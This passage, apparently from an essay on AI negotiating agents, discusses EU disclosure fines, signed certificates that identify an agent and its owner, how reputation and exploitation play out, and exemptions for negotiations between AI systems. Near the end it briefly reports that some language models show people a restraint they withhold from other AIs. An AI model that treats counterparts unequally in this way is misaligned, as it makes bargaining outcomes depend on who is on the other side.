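Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. If a company earned an extra €1 million a year by hiding its AI, the yearly chance of a €15 million fine would have to exceed one in fifteen to make hiding unprofitable. Customers are unlikely to supply the evidence needed for a fine, because people are poor at recognising AI in conversation. Regulators could collect it more cheaply by questioning the agents directly, and Gausen and colleagues have published their test for anyone to use.

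### Identifiers for AI agents

A fraudulent agent could claim to represent Matt Robb, so a buyer would need a way to verify that claim. The signatures in Friedman and Resnick's scheme suggest one. Robb could use a private key to sign a certificate that authorises his agent and lists what it may decide, and the buyer's software could check the signature before the buyer set out. The certificate would identify one agent and its owner, which would be more useful to know than whether the counterpart is an AI.

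Such identifiers would also give owners a better reason to build agents that treat people well. If agents are labelled only "AI", they all share one reputation, as the human candidates did in Jiang and colleagues' trust game, so an owner whose agent makes generous offers shares the benefit with rivals. An agent with a lasting name could keep the reputation it earned, if its owner could not easily replace the name after bad behaviour.

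A lasting name can also attract exploitation. In the simulation by Son and colleagues, defectors used identity codes to find the agents that never retaliated. An owner who gives a forgiving agent a verifiable name may help anyone who wants an easy bargain, including other AIs, find it.

The law also requires the least disclosure in negotiations between AIs. The European guidelines exempt exchanges between AI systems if the results are not meant to reach a person, so two AI delegates can settle a price without telling each other what they are. Their owners bear the result, so they may want identifiers even though no rule requires them. Some language models seem to show people a restraint that they do not show other AIs, so an agent that could prove it spoke for a person might get better terms. If that worked, every delegate's owner would want the same proof, and failing to offer it would again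 count against an agent.
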